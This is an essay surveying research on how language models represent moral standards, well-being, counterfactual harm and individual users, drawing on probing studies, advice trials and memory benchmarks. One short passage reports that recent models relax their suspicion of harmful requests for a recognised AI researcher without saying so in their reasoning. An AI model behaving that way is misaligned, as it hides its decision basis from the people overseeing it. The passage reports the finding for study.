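The models could tell the standards apart. When Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences and then had them complete "… is a matter of", the models favoured the annotators' chosen standard for 81–92% of phrases, compared with 20% for guessing. But the models' verdicts hardly depended on this information. The researchers tested this only in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, by removing the direction associated with moral words from the hidden state at one layer or replacing it with the direction of another standard. In seven of the eight, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2–11% and affected the other pairs less or not at all. The true influence could be larger, because a model may hold the same information in more than one place.

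The pairs about prudence matter most for an assistant because they concern a person's own interests. Forgetting the tent is bad mainly for the person who has to sleep outside. The models used the same attention heads to classify these phrases as they used for phrases about cruelty. But the phrases still describe someone's conduct, so the heads might have been responding to foolishness rather than to the harm it caused the person.

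To separate the two, the researchers wrote 66 pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing the raffle at a village fair. Three language models, rather than the human annotators, checked these pairs and kept 58. Without the word "morally", the heads' share on the 58 pairs was the same as on pairs about prudence and the other non-moral norms, and 1.22 times their share on pairs about things such as harvests. When the phrases ended in "morally", the share on the pairs about personal fortune was halfway between the shares on those two groups. So these models process "this went badly for her" much as they process "she did something badly", and a little differently from "the harvest was bad". This counts against the 2024 warning if it is taken literally to mean that nothing inside a model marks what is good or bad for someone.

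The models also encode who an action puts at risk. The researchers tested them on 23 pairs of phrases with the same scenario but different victims, such as driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" or "your own seatbelt". In 90% of cases, a classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the version that endangers someone else. The models' answers treated that version as worse in 11 of 28 combinations of model and wording, and never treated it as better. An assistant needs this distinction because its work for one person can affect others.

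It remains unclear how a model keeps different kinds of good apart when they conflict. If one general signal of goodness drives its verdicts, then a fine restaurant, a generous act and a choice that serves this particular user would all raise the same signal. The model would then need something else to keep it from recommending a fine restaurant that is bad for the user. Information about the standard is an obvious candidate, but it had only a small effect in these experiments. A test would need cases such as working through the night to finish a colleague's report, which is kind to the colleague but bad for whoever does it. The 227 pairs couldn't include many such cases, because the researchers dropped pairs in which a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one.

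### Moral foundations as directions

Psychologists disagree about whether morality is one thing. Moral Foundations Theory, an influential account associated with Jonathan Haidt, divides it into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. Care, which concerns suffering and protection from harm, is the foundation closest to the concept of benefit.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues looked for a direction for each of the five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios per foundation. To find the direction for care, for example, they averaged the hidden states for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for scenarios about other foundations or breaches of social convention. They then measured how far Reddit posts, which people had labelled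 by foundation, lay along each direction.

In all seven models that had not yet been fine-tuned, posts about each of the five moral foundations scored higher along that foundation's direction than comparison posts did. This supports the idea that models can learn moral distinctions as a by-product of predicting text. The scores overlap a lot, though the researchers call the directions highly separable. In the typical model, a randomly chosen post about authority, the best-separated foundation, outscored a comparison post about 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. For loyalty, the figure was 56%. Both figures come from the layers that separated the posts best.

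The directions nevertheless affected the models' answers. When Yu and colleagues added a moral foundation's direction to the hidden states, the models' scores on the matching part of a moral questionnaire rose roughly in proportion to how strongly it was added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Fine-tuning sharpened the care direction in one Llama model but blurred all five directions in a Qwen model of similar size.

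Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied three models of the OLMo family, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. A probe for each of six foundations learnt to separate moral sentences from neutral ones matched for topic and length. Reblitz-Richardson then compared the probes' directions u and v by their cosine,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

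which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average over all pairs of foundations was 0.26. For six non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammaticality, it was 0.013. The foundations are therefore distinct but share something that the other concepts don't. The shared part may be emotional charge and not morality, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would decide this. The probes were also nearly perfect at the very first layer, where context has barely altered the words, so vocabulary may explain much of their accuracy.

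Reblitz-Richardson could follow one model through training because its developers had published 37 early versions. At first, the directions for the different foundations were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.06. The average rose to 0.34 by step 5,000, then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000, so the model learned whatever the foundations share early in training.

The two studies disagree about how separate the moral foundations are. Yu and colleagues present their results as support for several irreducible moral dimensions, while Reblitz-Richardson emphasises the component the foundations share. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of comparison, because subtracting one moral average from another cancels whatever the two have in common, while subtracting the average for neutral sentences does not.

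Their disagreement about sanctity is harder to explain away. Sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models that Yu and colleagues studied, but in Reblitz-Richardson's models it most often grouped with care. Neither study found the division that the theory predicts, with care and fairness on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other. However, Reblitz-Richardson's test had too few possible groupings to reach statistical significance on any data. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the observed groupings to the statistics of the training text, where care and sanctity both involve protecting something. Yu and colleagues found loyalty and authority almost merged, and suspect that this is because training rewards compliance. Both explanations are guesses, since neither study measured the training text.

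Reblitz-Richardson also tested 300 short dilemmas that set one foundation against another. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to spare a dying patient hours of pain. If a model represents this dilemma using care and authority, the dilemma's direction should lie partly along the directions for those two foundations. The two foundations in a dilemma contributed about equally to its direction and accounted for about 12% of it, by squared length, compared with 4% for foundations that played no part in the dilemma. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension between two moral claims without having resolved it. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the probes only had to tell dilemmas from neutral text, a task that never required a verdict. Much of the remaining 88% may reflect the narrative style of the dilemmas, as Reblitz-Richardson notes.

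A label such as "care" can also overstate the moral content of what it labels. Two studies, by Yu and colleagues and by Liga and colleagues, used sparse autoencoders, which describe a hidden state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned list. Liga and colleagues found features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, but these mostly responded to the word "morally". Phrases about topics such as harvests, followed by "is morally", activated them 70–99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Yu and colleagues labelled their features with the help of GPT-5.1 and human checkers. Their list for care includes a feature for extreme suffering, but also one for low-calorie, nutritious food, and their list for authority includes one for the job titles of assistants. A developer who used the care features to monitor whether an assistant was taking its user's welfare into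 account could end up detecting talk about diets instead.

These experiments all used open models, because outside researchers can't inspect the hidden states of closed ones. None is close to the strongest assistants of late 2026. The shared circuit looked much the same in models from 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect it in larger ones. This is weaker evidence for assistants that reason at length before they act, because neither Liga and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues let the models reason before answering. Liga and colleagues also gave their fine-tuned models text without the chat format. The materials were almost all short English texts, and none described a particular user's needs.

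### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

In "mocking a crying child", the verb already indicates that the act is wrong. But a user planning a dinner may mention a daughter's coeliac disease between a complaint about parking and a remark about the weather, and the assistant has to notice that it matters. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority used scenarios that already highlight the morally relevant features.

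Kilov and colleagues compared the two kinds of case. They gave scenarios to GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, and to members of the public. Everyone had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and name any further information that might matter. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people then judged the answers two at a time. From these choices the researchers estimated a score β for each model, with the human answers set at zero, so that

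P(judge prefers the model's answer to the human one) = 1 / (1 + e^−β).

On 12 scenarios from published studies, no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task. GPT-4o was best at picking out relevant features, with a β of 0.33, so judges would prefer its list to a human one about 58% of the time. The researchers used 12 unpublished scenarios in the second experiment, with irrelevant details and without morally loaded language. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 at picking out features, Gemini −0.21 and DeepSeek −0.14, so judges would prefer their lists about 41%, 45% and 47% of the time. The other three models did not differ reliably from people.

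Shapelessness would predict roughly this failure, since the models did worse when the descriptions no longer contained the evaluation. But three of the six models coped, and the experiments differed in several ways. The second used new, noisier scenarios, and most of its judges lived in Britain instead of North America. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because it changed the content of models' answers very little in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. The novelty of the scenarios and the missing loaded words are likelier causes, but these results don't show which mattered more.

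The human baseline may also be unreliable. Kilov and colleagues chose the best human answer to each scenario, which favours the humans. In the second experiment they added answers from professional philosophers, and the judges rated these no higher than the public's on any of the five tasks. Perhaps philosophers are no better at noticing what matters. But the judges may also have failed to recognise better answers, or responded mainly to style, which would make the models' scores less informative too.

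Models did better at naming missing information. Four of the six beat the human answers on the published scenarios, with β between 0.16 and 0.22, and Gemini did so again on the new ones. However, the researchers had asked for missing information outright, whereas an assistant booking a table has to recognise without prompting that it hasn't been told whether anyone in the party uses a wheelchair.

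The six models date from 2024 and early 2025. Assistants have improved a great deal since then, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poor performance is weak evidence about its successors. Rerunning the second experiment on current assistants would take little effort, but it would need new scenarios, because Kilov and colleagues published theirs in 2025 and newer models may have trained on them.

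## The concept of benefiting someone

Liga and colleagues found that small language models encode something like good and bad fortune, but benefiting someone involves more than good fortune. An assistant that books a dinner for its user's benefit needs a standard of what is good for a person. It must also compare the dinner with the evening the user would otherwise have had, because a pleasant dinner doesn't benefit someone who would have enjoyed staying at home just as much. It has to choose in advance, so it also needs to predict how each evening would go.

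An assistant can have some of this without the rest. It might know that loneliness is bad for people but overlook that its user was going to see friends anyway. Or it might know exactly what would make a good evening for the user but be wrong about the trains.

### What is good for a person

Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three families, a division Derek Parfit made standard in 1984. According to hedonism, a life goes well for a person insofar as it contains pleasure rather than pain. According to desire theories, it goes well insofar as the person gets what they want. According to objective list theories, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

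Suppose a user asks, "Can you plan my week off?" Her messages show that she enjoys lying on a beach more than anything else. For ten years she has wanted above all to finish a novel, although writing makes her miserable. She hasn't seen her brother for three years, but she doesn't miss him or expect to enjoy a visit. A hedonist would book her a beach holiday. A desire theorist would find her a quiet cottage to write in, and an objective list theorist who thinks family ties are important might buy her a train ticket to her brother's.

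Each theory has a well-known difficulty. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any pleasant experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. Desire theories handle that case better, but people sometimes want things only because they lack information, like a diner who wants the oysters because he doesn't know they have gone bad. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if well informed, so an assistant would have to guess what those are. With an objective list, someone has to decide what belongs on it, and an assistant could conclude that a visit is good for a user who doesn't want it and won't enjoy it.

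Nobody concludes from this dispute that hedonists lack the concept of well-being. Hedonists and their opponents agree that food poisoning is bad for a diner and that a warm evening with old friends is usually good, and they agree about most other cases too, although they explain them differently. So booking the beach doesn't show that an assistant has failed to represent benefit, because it may only have taken a side in this old dispute.

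Errors on cases where all the theories agree, such as sending a coeliac child to a restaurant where everything contains wheat, are much better evidence of failure. Choices that depend on something no theory counts as good for the user are also much better evidence. A tester could vary how much the user enjoys beaches, how badly she wants to finish the novel and how close she is to her brother, and see whether the plan changes. If it changed only when the tester altered the hotels' star ratings, the assistant would be responding to the ratings rather than to what benefits the user.

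### When wishes and health conflict

The theories also disagree about the user with a heart condition who asks for a steakhouse. One could settle the case by scoring pleasure, health and everything else on a single scale and choosing the option with the highest total. London and Heidari (2023) object in *Beneficent Intelligence* that this assumes every part of a person's life can be traded against every other. They build instead on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

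On this approach, what people can do depends on their resources, their own characteristics and the society they live in. A two-storey house is safe shelter for someone with strong legs, but less safe for the same person at 85. London and Heidari recognise two kinds of meaningful benefit. The first improves a person's basic capabilities, especially by lifting them above the minimum everyone is entitled to. Nussbaum lists ten of these, including bodily health, affiliation and play. The second helps a person pursue their own life plan, meaning their considered view of what makes their life good. Anything less is a weak benefit. Their example is a smart speaker that saves its owner from reaching for a phone to play music. Most restaurant bookings are probably weak benefits too, unless the dinner matters to the user's life plan or the user would struggle to arrange it alone.

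Because a life plan can contain several goals, London and Heidari give each option a list of scores instead of one number. One option is better than another only if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. If the steakhouse scores 8 for pleasure and 3 for health, and a fish restaurant scores 6 and 7, neither is better. A grill that scored 8 and 7 would be better than both. An assistant that represented benefit this way would sometimes find no best option for its user and would have to leave the choice to her. That seems right in the steakhouse example, but it is awkward when the assistant has to book a table by a deadline.

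London and Heidari also distinguish a person's considered values from passing preferences, and use this distinction to explain when someone may override another person's choice. In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One needs an uptown train but, absorbed in the conversation, steps onto a downtown one, and his friend pulls him off. She is justified because she knows what he would choose on reflection, he is unaware of a relevant fact, she has no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm is minor compared with taking the wrong train. She would not be justified if she had injured him or stopped the whole train.

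An assistant planning a dinner nearly always has time to message the user. If she doesn't know that the steakhouse serves nothing suitable for her heart, the assistant should tell her. If she knows and still wants steak, that may well be her considered choice. London and Heidari accept that people sometimes choose to live below a threshold they could reach, and they think respect for a person limits how far others may interfere.

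This account would be hard for an assistant to apply, because the assistant would have to tell a user's considered values from passing preferences using little more than the user's messages. The account also treats those values as fixed, but an assistant that someone consults every day could change them. London and Heidari say they don't intend their model to be programmed into a machine, which they expect would raise serious ethical and technical problems.

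### Better off than what?

The usual philosophical account defines harm as the reverse of benefit: an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into mathematics. They compare the action with a default action, such as giving no treatment. If U is how good an outcome is for the person, then

benefit = max(0, U(what happened) − U(what would have happened)),

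harm = max(0, U(what would have happened) − U(what happened)).

Averaging over everything that might happen gives

E[U | action] − E[U | default] = E[benefit] − E[harm].

An action can therefore improve outcomes on average while harming many people, if it benefits others by more. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60% of those who would have died and has no effect on anyone else. Treatment B cures 80% of all patients and kills the other 20%. If B is equally likely to kill patients who would have died and patients who would have lived, the outcomes for 100 patients are as follows:

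| | Live either way | Saved by treatment | Killed, would have lived | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment B | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Eighty percent of patients survive with either treatment. If U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, A has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0, while B has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer A because it never harms anyone, since every patient who dies after taking it would also have died untreated.

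The two treatments would look the same in a trial that recorded only survival, with 50% of patients surviving without treatment and 80% surviving with either A or B. Nobody ever observes the same patient both with and without treatment, so many different tables fit these figures. The harm could be anywhere from 0, if everyone who dies after treatment would have died anyway, to 0.2, if all 20 would have lived without it. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a later critique that shares its main title with the original paper, makes the general point that a trial can only put bounds on the harm, because it shows how outcomes are distributed under each treatment but not how they pair up in individuals. Narrowing those bounds requires knowing how the treatment works, and even the figure of 10 for treatment B depends on an assumption about how the drug kills.

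This matters for assistants because Richens and colleagues also proved a result about objectives. Suppose that an agent pursues any objective that depends only on its actions, their circumstances and their outcomes, and not on what would otherwise have happened. Under fairly weak conditions, the world can change in some way that leads the agent to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if developers retrain it afterwards. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for harm,

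V = U − λ × harm,

where λ is how strongly the agent avoids causing harm. With λ at 0.5, treatment A scores 0.80 and treatment B 0.75.

One of their examples is an AI assistant that manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 but could make a loss. The assistant can scale the investment up to 20 times, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever happens. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss. An assistant that instead penalises variation in returns, as investors often do, never makes the trade, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. Its objective treats losses from the market the same as losses from its own actions. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces Alice's expected return, and makes the trade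 if it is averse enough to harm.

Penalizing harm can reduce benefit only slightly. Using trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues estimated that a dose somewhat below the most effective one would cut expected harm by 90% and the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

### Objections to the baseline

All of these figures depend on the choice of default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern propose a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes them to be worse off than they would be under some alternative. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, measures the amount as

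harm = max(0, min(d, U(alternative)) − U(what happened)),

where d is the default level and the alternative is the one that gives the largest result. If patients can expect a cure, treatment A now harms 16% of them, because B would have cured 80% of the 20 who die after taking A. Treatment B harms 20%. It is still the more harmful, but the gap has narrowed, and A is no longer harmless.

A default level also explains some ordinary disagreements. Suppose a diner with $30 in cash leaves a $15 tip on a $100 bill. Where waiters depend on tips of 20%, she has left the waiter $5 short, but in a country where nobody expects a tip, she has done him no harm. Beckers and colleagues think this flexibility is an advantage, since people who disagree about harm often disagree about what the victim was entitled to expect.

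Richens and colleagues reply that comparing an action with every alternative turns mere failures to help into harms. In one example, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf club, not knowing that Eve is about to rob him and wouldn't dare if he were holding one. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* implies that Alice harmed Bob, although most people would say that she only failed to help him. Richens and colleagues would rather let the question determine the default, which would be no treatment if someone asks whether a drug is harmful, and the standard treatment if someone asks whether a doctor was negligent. They give no general method for choosing the default.

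Statisticians have a different complaint. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that when the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to harm will in general let more people die. In the example above, a hypothetical treatment C that harmed nobody and saved 78 patients in 100 would score 0.78 against B's 0.75, so a doctor following the rule would choose C and lose two more patients in every 100 than with B. Whether to accept those deaths to avoid killing other patients is a moral question that the formula doesn't settle. The choice may matter less in everyday cases. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that people who use counterfactuals and people who reject them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings, which presumably include most restaurant bookings.

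For an assistant, the natural baseline is often what the user would have done alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses such a baseline for software that helps experts classify things. The software harms an expert's decision only if the expert would have been right without it. Suppose a user would have booked a pizzeria worth 5 to her, the assistant books a Thai restaurant worth 6, and the best restaurant in town was worth 9. The assistant has benefited her by 1, though it could have done better by 3. This baseline is flawed too, because people who rely on an assistant for years may get worse at choosing for themselves, which would make the assistant seem more beneficial.

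A benefit measured against any of these baselines may not look like an improvement. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested whether using a well-being app for six weeks raised American college students' well-being and whether it protected them against a decline. A student who feels worse during exam season has still benefited if she would have felt even worse without the app.

As with theories of well-being, an assistant can have the concept and still use a disputed baseline. Ignoring the baseline would be better evidence that it lacks the concept. If a user mentions that a friend has already booked them a table for Friday, the assistant should place much less value on a second booking, however good the restaurant. Researchers could test assistants on pairs of cases like this. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think such tests can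 work, by proving that an AI system's behaviour limits what it could believe about the harm its decisions cause. Researchers can infer these beliefs only approximately, and the proof assumes that the data record how well off people end up.

### How far ahead an assistant must see

Even with the right baseline, the assistant must still predict what will happen. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that nearly all the consequences of people's actions are unpredictable. He imagines a bandit in southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Sparing a life changes who is born later, and so do many trivial acts, because a dinner that runs ten minutes late can change which child a couple conceives. Such effects spread for centuries and are far larger than the ones anybody can foresee. Lenman concludes that if the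 right action is the one with the best consequences overall, people have almost no idea which actions are right.

Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make actions right or wrong. Benefiting a user is a narrower aim, since most of those distant consequences happen to other people. But a smaller version of the problem arises within the user's own life. She might meet her future husband at the Thai restaurant, or be hit by a car on the way there.

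The usual reply is that a choice need only be reasonable given what the chooser can know. The expected difference between two restaurants is the sum of the expected differences in their foreseeable and unforeseeable effects. If the assistant has no more reason to expect a future husband or a car accident at one restaurant than at the other, the expected difference in unforeseeable effects is zero, and it can compare the restaurants on food and price alone. Lenman doubts that ignorance entitles anyone to treat the chances as equal. Even so, requiring more of an assistant would hold it to a standard that no human adviser meets.

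The reply works less well for larger decisions. Hilary Greaves pointed out in 2016 that there are often particular reasons to expect both good and bad distant effects, and no obvious way to weigh them against each other. If a user asks whether to leave a secure job and retrain as a nurse, the effects on her income, her marriage and her health don't cancel out just because they are hard to estimate. A reasonable assistant would explain these considerations and how uncertain they are. It would be at fault if it overlooked her mortgage, but not for failing to know how her life would have gone.

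### Whether AI advice leaves people better off

Researchers have measured the quality of AI advice in two ways, by asking people how good it seems and by finding out how those who received it were doing later.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took the first approach. They sampled 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post they collected two highly rated human replies, including the top-rated one, and new replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They then asked 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and personal trainers, to judge the replies without knowing who or what had written them. The raters scored both models above the human replies for effectiveness, clarity, support and fit to the person. The models' lead grew when the researchers asked raters to imagine the person following the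 advice for several months and to rank the replies by long-term benefit.

But the raters only imagined the benefit, because nobody contacted the people who had written the posts. Their judgements may also have depended partly on presentation. In the 25 cases used for a follow-up experiment, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words, compared with 113 for the top Reddit replies. In that experiment, 49 new raters compared versions of the human and GPT-4o replies that a language model had revised, in some cases using the earlier raters' suggestions. These new raters favoured human replies revised without the suggestions when choosing the best reply overall, but favoured revised GPT-4o replies for long-term benefit.

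*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The trial recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The rest, chosen at random, talked to it about their hobbies. Participants answered questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and life satisfaction before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later. About 95% completed the last round.

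By the follow-up, 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, and the figure stayed above 60% even when the stakes were high. Yet their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. It was slightly lower straight after the conversation, by 0.09 on a combined scale, and at follow-up the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. People who followed the advice did report larger improvements than people who didn't, but so did people in the hobby group who followed the model's suggestions. This suggests that whether people follow advice depends partly on the person, such as their readiness to make changes, as well as on the advice.

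These results show that the rated quality of advice and its effect on later well-being can differ widely, although the two studies are too dissimilar to compare directly. The trial doesn't show that the advice was useless, because the comparison group also talked to the same chatbot. Both groups felt better for a while, and without a group that had no conversation, we can't tell how either would have fared alone. The trial also had no group that took its problems to a human adviser, and a single conversation with a good friend might not raise someone's well-being three weeks later either.

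The averages could also hide harm to individuals. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each group got noticeably worse on a measure of depression or anxiety. The similar rates are reassuring, but as with the survival figures for treatments A and B, they would look the same if advice had made some people worse and protected an equal number of others. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an action with the better average outcome can still leave a large share of people worse off if its effects vary enough from person to person.

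Questionnaires are only a proxy for well-being. Most of those in the trial asked how people felt, which fits hedonism better than the other theories. Someone who took the model's advice, left a comfortable job and began training as a nurse might be tired and anxious three weeks later, yet closer to what she most wants. Three weeks is also a very short time in which to judge career advice. Still, a questionnaire answered afterwards can detect an effect that the adviser failed to foresee, unlike a rating given during or just after the conversation.

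Health studies have the same gap between what is easy to measure and what matters to the patient. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used either of the two specially designed versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. They answered right after the conversation, so their answers can't show how the appointments went. In an earlier randomised trial described by the Oxford Internet Institute, nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios and worked out what was wrong and what to do next. This tested their decisions, which is closer to measuring benefit than asking whether they feel confident. According to the University of Oxford, the trial found that chatbots can give inaccurate and inconsistent advice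 to people asking about their symptoms.

Both the Reddit study and the British trial used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Current assistants are far more capable, but that may not be enough, since the raters in the Reddit study slightly preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on most measures. It is also unclear what the British result implies about the concept of benefit. GPT-4o may have judged reasonably what would help each person, but had little effect because one conversation can change so little. Or it may have been producing what good advice usually sounds like. To test this, researchers could give an assistant the transcripts and background questionnaires from such a trial and ask it to predict which kinds of participants did better with advice than with a chat about hobbies. If its predictions matched the differences between the randomised groups, and were more accurate than predictions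 based on how good the advice sounded, that would be evidence that the assistant can distinguish advice that benefits someone from advice that only seems to.

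## Knowing which user is being helped

An assistant can't predict who would gain from a piece of advice unless it knows something about the person, because the same advice can help one user and injure another. Suppose many people ask an assistant how to lose weight, and it considers suggesting that they fast for 16 hours a day. The plan is worth +1 to 98% of them and −30 to the 2% who have an eating disorder. The average values are

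everyone gets the plan: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−30) = +0.38

the 2% don't get it: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = +0.98.

An assistant that treats all users alike recommends the plan because 0.38 is greater than zero. It may know exactly what fasting does to people with and without an eating disorder and still injure one user in fifty.

The assistant doesn't need to be certain about a user to do better than this. If p is the probability that a particular user has an eating disorder, the plan is worth

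(1 − p) − 30p = 1 − 31p,

which is positive only if p is below 1/31, or about 3.2%. A remark about feeling guilty after meals might raise p from 2% to 4%, and that is enough to make the plan a bad bet. Weak evidence about a user can therefore be very valuable when the possible harm is much larger than the benefit. It also has a cost, because at 4% the assistant withholds the plan from 24 people who would have gained for every one it protects.

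### Where a user model comes from

An assistant can learn about its user from what the user says, how they write, and earlier conversations. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the information a system retains about a user from the part it assembles for a given request. When a user with an eating disorder asks about fasting, the system may never have received information about the disorder, or it may have stored that information but left it out for this request.

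Users seem to know fairly well which facts matter. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) gave two groups a list of 14 facts about a person, such as income and debt. For each topic, 100 regular users of language models ranked the facts by how likely they would be to mention them when asking for advice, and ten professionals ranked them by their relevance to safe advice. The two groups' top five shared an average of 4.5 facts on health topics and 3.75 on financial topics. But people may not mention the facts they say they would. A ranking averaged over 100 people is also weak evidence about those with the most reason to keep quiet. For example, someone with an eating disorder who wants a fasting plan may well not mention the disorder.

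Models also respond to hints that users never meant as information. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared conversations that contained demographic cues with matched neutral ones in five models. The cues changed the models' recommendations, and the size of the change correlated with the size of an internal signal, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal for one cue could suppress that cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. Whether other cues kept their influence depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

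A user's wording mostly indicates which group they belong to, and the group may be a poor guide to the person. If 4% of young women who asked about fasting had an eating disorder, an assistant that knew only a user's age and gender would refuse a fasting plan to every young woman and give one to every middle-aged man with the disorder.

Transluce's *User awareness in frontier models* reports that recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher. The models rarely mention this in their reasoning, so a developer who reads the reasoning would usually miss it.

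Memory can supply what a user doesn't repeat, but it goes out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and mentions, months later, having broken a leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped, but an assistant planning next week's commute should realise that it has. *STALE* includes 400 cases like this, with the two remarks hidden among up to 150,000 tokens of conversation. It tests each model by asking outright whether the old fact still holds, by making a request that assumes it does, and by making an ordinary request that depends on the new fact.

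Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the ordinary models, with 55% of its answers correct overall, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, Gemini recognised 92% of outdated facts when asked directly. It adapted to the new fact in 71% of ordinary requests but challenged only 30% of requests that assumed the old one. When the new remark affected the old fact indirectly, as a broken leg affects cycling, these figures fell to 69%, 55% and 14%.

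Some of these cases are debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions a desert scorpion in their boot. This is meant to show that they have moved, but they could be on holiday. Unclear cases can't explain the drop from 92% to 30%, however, because the questions concerned the same users and remarks. The model could identify the fact as out of date but still failed to use this when the user's request implied otherwise.

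Newer models and better record-keeping may both improve results. Chao and colleagues built a memory system that selects which old facts to retire when new information arrives. It raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, from 9% to 68%. Most of the gain came from recognising outdated facts and rejecting false assumptions, and the system still adapted to the new fact in fewer than half of ordinary requests.

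Outdated facts also caused most of the bad recommendations examined in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), accounting for 16 of the best agent's 25 errors. An assistant can also use a memory where it doesn't belong, which *PersistBench* (2026) calls "cross-domain leakage" and tests for. An assistant that remembers a user's eating disorder should consider it before suggesting a fast, but probably not when the user orders a birthday cake for a colleague.

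### Looking for a user model in the hidden states

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known search for a user model inside a language model. The researchers studied Llama-2-Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Real conversations labelled with users' attributes were hard to find, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having this model and GPT-3.5 play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To read the model's estimate of each attribute, they added a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of a conversation and trained a probe on the last hidden state.

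The probes were right at least 94% of the time. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. But the added words are the same in every conversation about a given attribute, so the last hidden state initially contains no information about the user. The rise in accuracy shows only that the model moves information from the conversation into that state.

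That information may be little more than vocabulary. Garg compared these probes with a classifier that counted only words, word pairs and short strings of letters. The classifier did about as well as the probes, even when it had only the user's side of the conversation.

| Attribute | Probe on hidden states (Chen and colleagues) | Wording of the user's messages alone (Garg) | Steering changed the answer as intended (Chen and colleagues) |
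|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 groups) | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender (2) | 94% | 91% | 93% |
| Education (3) | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status (3) | 97% | 95% | 97% |

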